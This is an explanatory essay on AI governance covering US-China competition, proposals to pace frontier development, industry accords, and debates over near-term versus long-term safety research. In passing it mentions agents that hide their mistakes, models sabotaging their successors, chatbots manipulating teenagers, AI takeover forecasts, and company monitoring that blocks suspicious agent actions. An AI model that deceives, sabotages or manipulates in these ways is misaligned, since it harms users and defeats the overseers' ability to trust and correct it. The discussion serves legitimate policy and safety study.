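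ChinaTalk describes Chinese AI companies as "drafting" behind American ones, as cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader. They train models on the output of American ones, buy training material more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that have already worked. The estimate starts from the Institute for Progress's finding that leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Past trends suggest that this alone should give the US companies a 13-month lead, but the institute estimates that training on American models' output lets Chinese companies close about half of that gap.

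These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of their lead US companies would lose under a limit on computing power. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. By that calculation, companies that gave up half their computing power would lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restricting computing power or automated research would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it.

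A release delay might shrink the American lead even less, perhaps hardly at all. If American companies held back their models for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them. The public would have older models from both countries.

The evidence behind these estimates is thin, and China may be gaining less from following close behind US developers. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests has cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. If this lasts, China should fall further behind and the US would have more time to slow down, but delaying releases would do less to hold China back. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around these defences, and customers can still see the code a model writes and the actions it takes. The theft of model weights would also erase a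 lead much faster than ordinary competition would.

ChinaTalk's estimates therefore support a slowdown of a few months without an agreement with China. For example, a legal wait that postponed automated research by two months would fit within a lead of 6 or 7 months, but a slowdown of several years would not. Lifland thinks it would take several years to make the risk very small, so he considers international coordination necessary.

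### Who would write and check the rules?

The companies calling for a slowdown are already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that they would write the rules and shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also complains that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it.

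Rules for frontier models would not apply to a company like Argil unless it began building such models. The objection still has some force, because a challenger that did catch up would face the same requirements with fewer lawyers and evaluators. Fist and colleagues accept the objection as a constraint on policy. They would avoid any regulation likely to concentrate power in a few companies, and any measure that systematically disadvantages careful companies.

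Leaving AI companies alone can also concentrate power. Fist and Khan note that these companies already use their best models for weeks or months before releasing them. If progress accelerates, a company's internal AI could become far more capable than anything the public has. Delaying releases would widen that gap, but requiring companies to wait before using a new model for internal research would limit the advantage they could gain from it.

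Checking compliance is hard even within one country. Nathan Lambert argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a further loophole, because work on monitoring or reliability may also make a model more capable, and the company decides what counts as safety research. An international agreement would need checks that countries could rely on without trusting one another. Fist and colleagues want the US to speed up work on technology for these checks now, because their preferred form of pacing would be impossible without preparation.

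### Stopping completely, or not slowing at all

Slowing AI development also delays any benefits of the next models. In his September essay, Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Supporters of a slowdown reply that existing models would stay available. 80,000 Hours argues that people have barely begun to use what today's AI can do, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* predicts that current abilities will support years of innovation. This reply addresses the fear of economic stagnation better than it addresses Amodei's example, since a patient may need a treatment that only a more capable model could help discover in time.

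The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Semafor describes one version, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the US and China stop frontier research for a couple of years while they build safeguards. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Paul Christiano, who helped develop feedback training and debate, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

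People who want an international pause disagree about whether a careful company should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks pressing careful companies to do so could leave less careful ones in charge if no international agreement follows. Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

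A commenter on StanislavKrym's post shows what such a reason might look like. If a careful company thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well if it stays in the race and a 60% chance if it leaves, it should stay. But leaving might also help bring about an international pause. Suppose that such a pause would raise the chance to 95%, and would not happen otherwise. If *q* is the probability that leaving brings it about, the company should leave only if

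$$0.95q + 0.6(1-q) > 0.8$$

or if *q* is above about 57%. The threshold falls if the company is less confident in its own safety work. At 65% instead of 80%, it is only about 14%. So much of the disagreement depends on how much safer the careful company really is, and how much influence its departure would have.

The leaders of the two countries with the most advanced AI oppose any slowdown. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook".

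### What governments have agreed

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* sets out its four layers:

1. Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and tries to ensure that they do not hack other systems.
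2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses them.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process.

The accord therefore supports outside evaluation but does not limit the pace of development. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not name a common auditor or testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards, and Altman sees a discussion of perplexity as one way to advance that work. The signatories also accepted that turning these steps into law might make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the accord as companies taking responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

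In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote that coordinated pacing of AI development was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require confidential reports on the risks of models that companies use internally and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but those provisions would not make companies wait before using a new model. Amodei welcomes a US-China hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could help the two countries respond to an accident but does not commit either to slowing down.

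## Do near-term and long-term safety work compete?

Pacing, capability thresholds and scalable oversight all target severe future harms. Some critics think this work takes attention and money away from people AI already harms, for example through biased decisions, deepfakes or lost jobs. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The UK House of Lords called fears about human survival exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, critics of the AI industry, argue that such fears suit technology companies.

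The opposite claim is that making today's products safe crowds out work on future systems. Häggström found hardly anyone asking researchers who study present harms to step aside, so this claim is mostly about companies. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, expect companies to favour alignment work that makes products more useful over work that reduces large-scale risks. Competition discourages spending that brings no advantage over rivals. Users quickly notice when a model becomes more helpful, but a reduction in the risk of catastrophe is hard to measure. A company may also earn much of the value its models create while bearing only part of the damage from a disaster.

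The first claim separates work on ordinary harms from work on extreme ones, while the second separates work on current models from work on future ones. A weapons filter on a current model therefore counts as catastrophe prevention under the first claim and product safety under the second.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the first claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK. One group read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much impact they would have.

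The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table compares these ratings with the control group's. The last column comes from the third and largest experiment.

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
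|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood (1–10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42, just short of significance after correction | +0.11, not significant |

The correction is needed because, with so many hypotheses tested, some would look significant by chance. Only the fall in perceived impact supports the distraction claim, and it did not recur. People in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

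These results are good evidence against a simple effect on individual opinion, but they don't measure competition for resources. People can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10, but a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose what they inspect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments don't show how warnings affect funding and regulators' attention, and it cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

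Häggström explains why warnings about catastrophe could either reduce or increase the attention institutions give to present harms. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year on AI's effects, 20 about catastrophe and 80 about present harms. If the total stays fixed and articles about catastrophe rise to 50, those about present harms fall to 50. But if the warnings make editors more interested in AI and the total rises to 140, 90 are about present harms.

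Early evidence suggests that the total attention and resources for near-term and long-term work are growing rather than fixed. Häggström cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the rest of the year after that spring's open letters on extreme risks. But GPT-4 came out at about the same time and could explain much of the rise. An experiment by Friedrich avoids that problem and found that people who first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of action on present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and suggests assuming that claims of distraction are false unless someone shows otherwise. That assumption is too strong for budgets, which nobody has tested in this way.

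Campaigners who want long-term measures may even have reason to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation. They tested messages about jobs, relationships and mental health on 1,063 people, and report that such messages raise public concern.

### What companies publish and fund

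Published research partly supports the complaint that present harms are neglected. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company safety research concentrated on alignment and testing before release. Only 4% of all the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas of everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, and only four papers overall covered moderation and filtering.

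Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk. But universities have weaker commercial incentives, and only 6% of their papers covered the same areas, which weakens that explanation. The figures also depend on keywords in titles and abstracts. Research before release is not necessarily long-term work, since most feedback training improves the next product. The results therefore fit the second claim about as well as the first.

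It is hard to infer a company's priorities from its publications, as a newer count shows. Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs research is safety*, had a language model classify the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Safety's share of publications was growing at OpenAI, growing slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But a commenter pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another noted that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate safety's true share of research.

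The number of safety staff is uncertain too. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that the research firm Glass.ai used LinkedIn profiles and other public sources to estimate that 373 people worked full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of more than 11,000 employees. The first three companies said the figures were too low but did not provide their own.

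Anthropic has since reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. When work advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the true share may be higher. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) also notes that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a large model.

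These counts don't separate safety work on current models from work on future ones, so they can't show whether one crowds out the other. They suggest that both compete for resources mainly with capability research and serving paying customers. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible within a year.

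Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models this wider competition. A company divides its computing power into shares for capability research (*x*), safety research (*s*) and customers (*i*), so that

$$x + s + i = 1$$

In Gan's example, a company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and the pace of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it gets. If the company doubled safety's share by cutting capability research from 50% to 45%, research would slow by only about 5%, because √(45/50) ≈ 0.95. If it took the five points from customers instead, they would lose a ninth of their computing power.

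In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, Gan finds that diverting more resources from customers to safety research, especially early on, lowers the chance to 51%. Customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. These numbers depend on assumptions about the risks and the benefit of safety research, so they are not forecasts. The model also treats safety research as a single activity. Still, it shows that the share of resources given to safety is a choice, and that neither kind of safety work has to grow at the other's expense.

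### How safety work can increase risk

Feedback training is the main example of safety work that advances capabilities as a side effect. It made models more helpful as well as more willing to refuse. ChatGPT was trained this way and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch. In the discussion of Paul Christiano's essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to feedback training.

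Christiano argues that training models to imitate good answers works nearly as well as feedback training, and that companies would increasingly have adopted feedback training anyway. Other commenters credit ChatGPT's success to its free, simple chat window. Comparing versions of GPT-3 with and without feedback training doesn't show how much that training helped, because the two versions may also have learned from different data.

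The effect on timing may be small. The commenter guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Another commenter estimated that such an increase would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. The first commenter thought this money might count three to five times as much as other AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards advanced AI. These figures are all guesses, but even one week is more than the two or three days that the AI Futures Project expects Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay to gain.

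Guest and colleagues describe four ways in which alignment work can backfire:

- **Faster capability gains:** a more useful model earns money for the next one and helps to build it. Some findings also carry over directly. One team said that its method for handling longer texts "would not have been possible" without ideas from research into how networks work inside.
- **False security:** visible progress persuades people that a system is safe, so they drop other precautions.
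- **A dangerous valley:** a model becomes safe enough for its developer to release, but not safe enough for the public.
- **A bad principal:** a model follows its owner's wishes faithfully, and the owner wants to do harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how the valley arises. Suppose that releasing a model is worth $3 billion to society, including $1 billion that goes to the developer. A disaster would cost society $100 billion, including $10 billion that the developer would pay. The developer gains from release if the chance of disaster is below 10%, but society gains only if it is below 3%. Alignment work that lowers the risk from 15% to 5% therefore leaves society worse off, because the developer now releases a model it would have held back. Lowering the risk to 1% would benefit both the developer and society.

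Better alignment can close this gap only if it goes far enough, so Guest and colleagues would let regulators block releases that are too risky for society. They also recommend outside audits and tight security for model weights. To limit capability gains, they want governments and charities to fund the work that reduces risk most relative to how much it increases usefulness. Examples include detecting unusual behaviour and deliberately building small misbehaving models to study.

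Christiano objects that side effects matter little when so many people already work full time on capabilities, and Guest and colleagues accept this for incidental discoveries. A commenter replies that if others would have developed feedback training anyway, early safety work on it achieved nothing, and that otherwise the work did harm. Christiano answers that doing something sooner and differently still matters, and that one has to weigh any harm against the benefits. Experts also disagree about which projects reduce risk most, so funders could easily choose badly. Even so, Guest and colleagues expect alignment work to do much more good than harm if funders take precautions.

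### Safety tests that measure capability

It is harder to fund the right work if a safety test mostly measures something else. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how closely safety scores follow general ability. For 26 chat models, they combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to capture as much as possible of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by safety and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

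$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. If both lists rank five models in the same order except that the last two are swapped, the result is 0.9.

Two common alignment tests correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 sets of questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore train a larger model, score better on these alignment tests and present this as progress in safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

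A safety property that correlates highly with capability can still matter, since a more capable model may cause fewer accidents. But the score alone can't show whether safety research caused the improvement. A low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety test's correlation with capability. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may have changed.

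### What serves both kinds of work

Logs of models in real use can help researchers study both present and future harms. The same logs could reveal a chatbot that encourages self-harm and an agent that hides its mistakes. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give verified academics small samples of logs and let accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, while regulators could demand everything. They compare this to the rule that banks must report suspicious transactions, under which a bank is protected from lawsuits if it files in good faith.

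Some of this is already happening inside AI companies. OpenAI began publishing regular reports on unexpected behaviour in September 2026, starting with six cases. Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take. In August it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. These checks protect its systems now and give researchers examples of misbehaviour to study before they rely on more capable agents. Anthropic also plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor such figures, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

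Security and evaluation staff can also serve both near-term and long-term safety, but only if their responsibilities cover both. An evaluator with access to an AI company's research agents but not its customers' conversations may catch sabotage and miss a chatbot that manipulates teenagers.

### Proposals to bridge the divide

Seth Baum suggested in 2018 that the important division was between people who develop AI out of intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. The second group could work together on social norms, technical research and policy that improve AI of any kind. A year later, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the split between near-term and long-term concerns a mistake and asked researchers to study the links between them. Häggström thinks language models have made those links much more obvious.

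Baum's proposal is most convincing where the two groups want the same thing, such as more researchers who care about AI's effects. It is less useful to a funder who can pay for only one of two projects.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a more practical approach in 2021, based on what legal scholars call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a policy without having to agree on the reasons for it. Incident reporting suits this approach well. But people can disagree again when they have to decide whether an "incident" includes a discriminatory loan decision, an attempt at sabotage or both.

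The University of Cambridge paper *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends studying effects that are likely in the next 5 to 15 years, because they are close enough to predict from current research and far enough away to influence. This assumes that human-level AI will arrive after that period. If the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 is right, the problems considered long-term will arrive before the mid-term ones.

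Even people who agree on principles have to divide scarce resources. A team with one month of evaluators' time may have to choose between testing how a chatbot treats distressed users and testing whether a model would sabotage its successor. The two kinds of work can also require opposite rules about openness. Strauss and colleagues want outsiders to see much more of what companies know, while Guest and colleagues would consider sharing some findings only with people working on safeguards, because they could also speed up dangerous capabilities. Guest and colleagues concede that this secrecy would make the research harder to check and build on.
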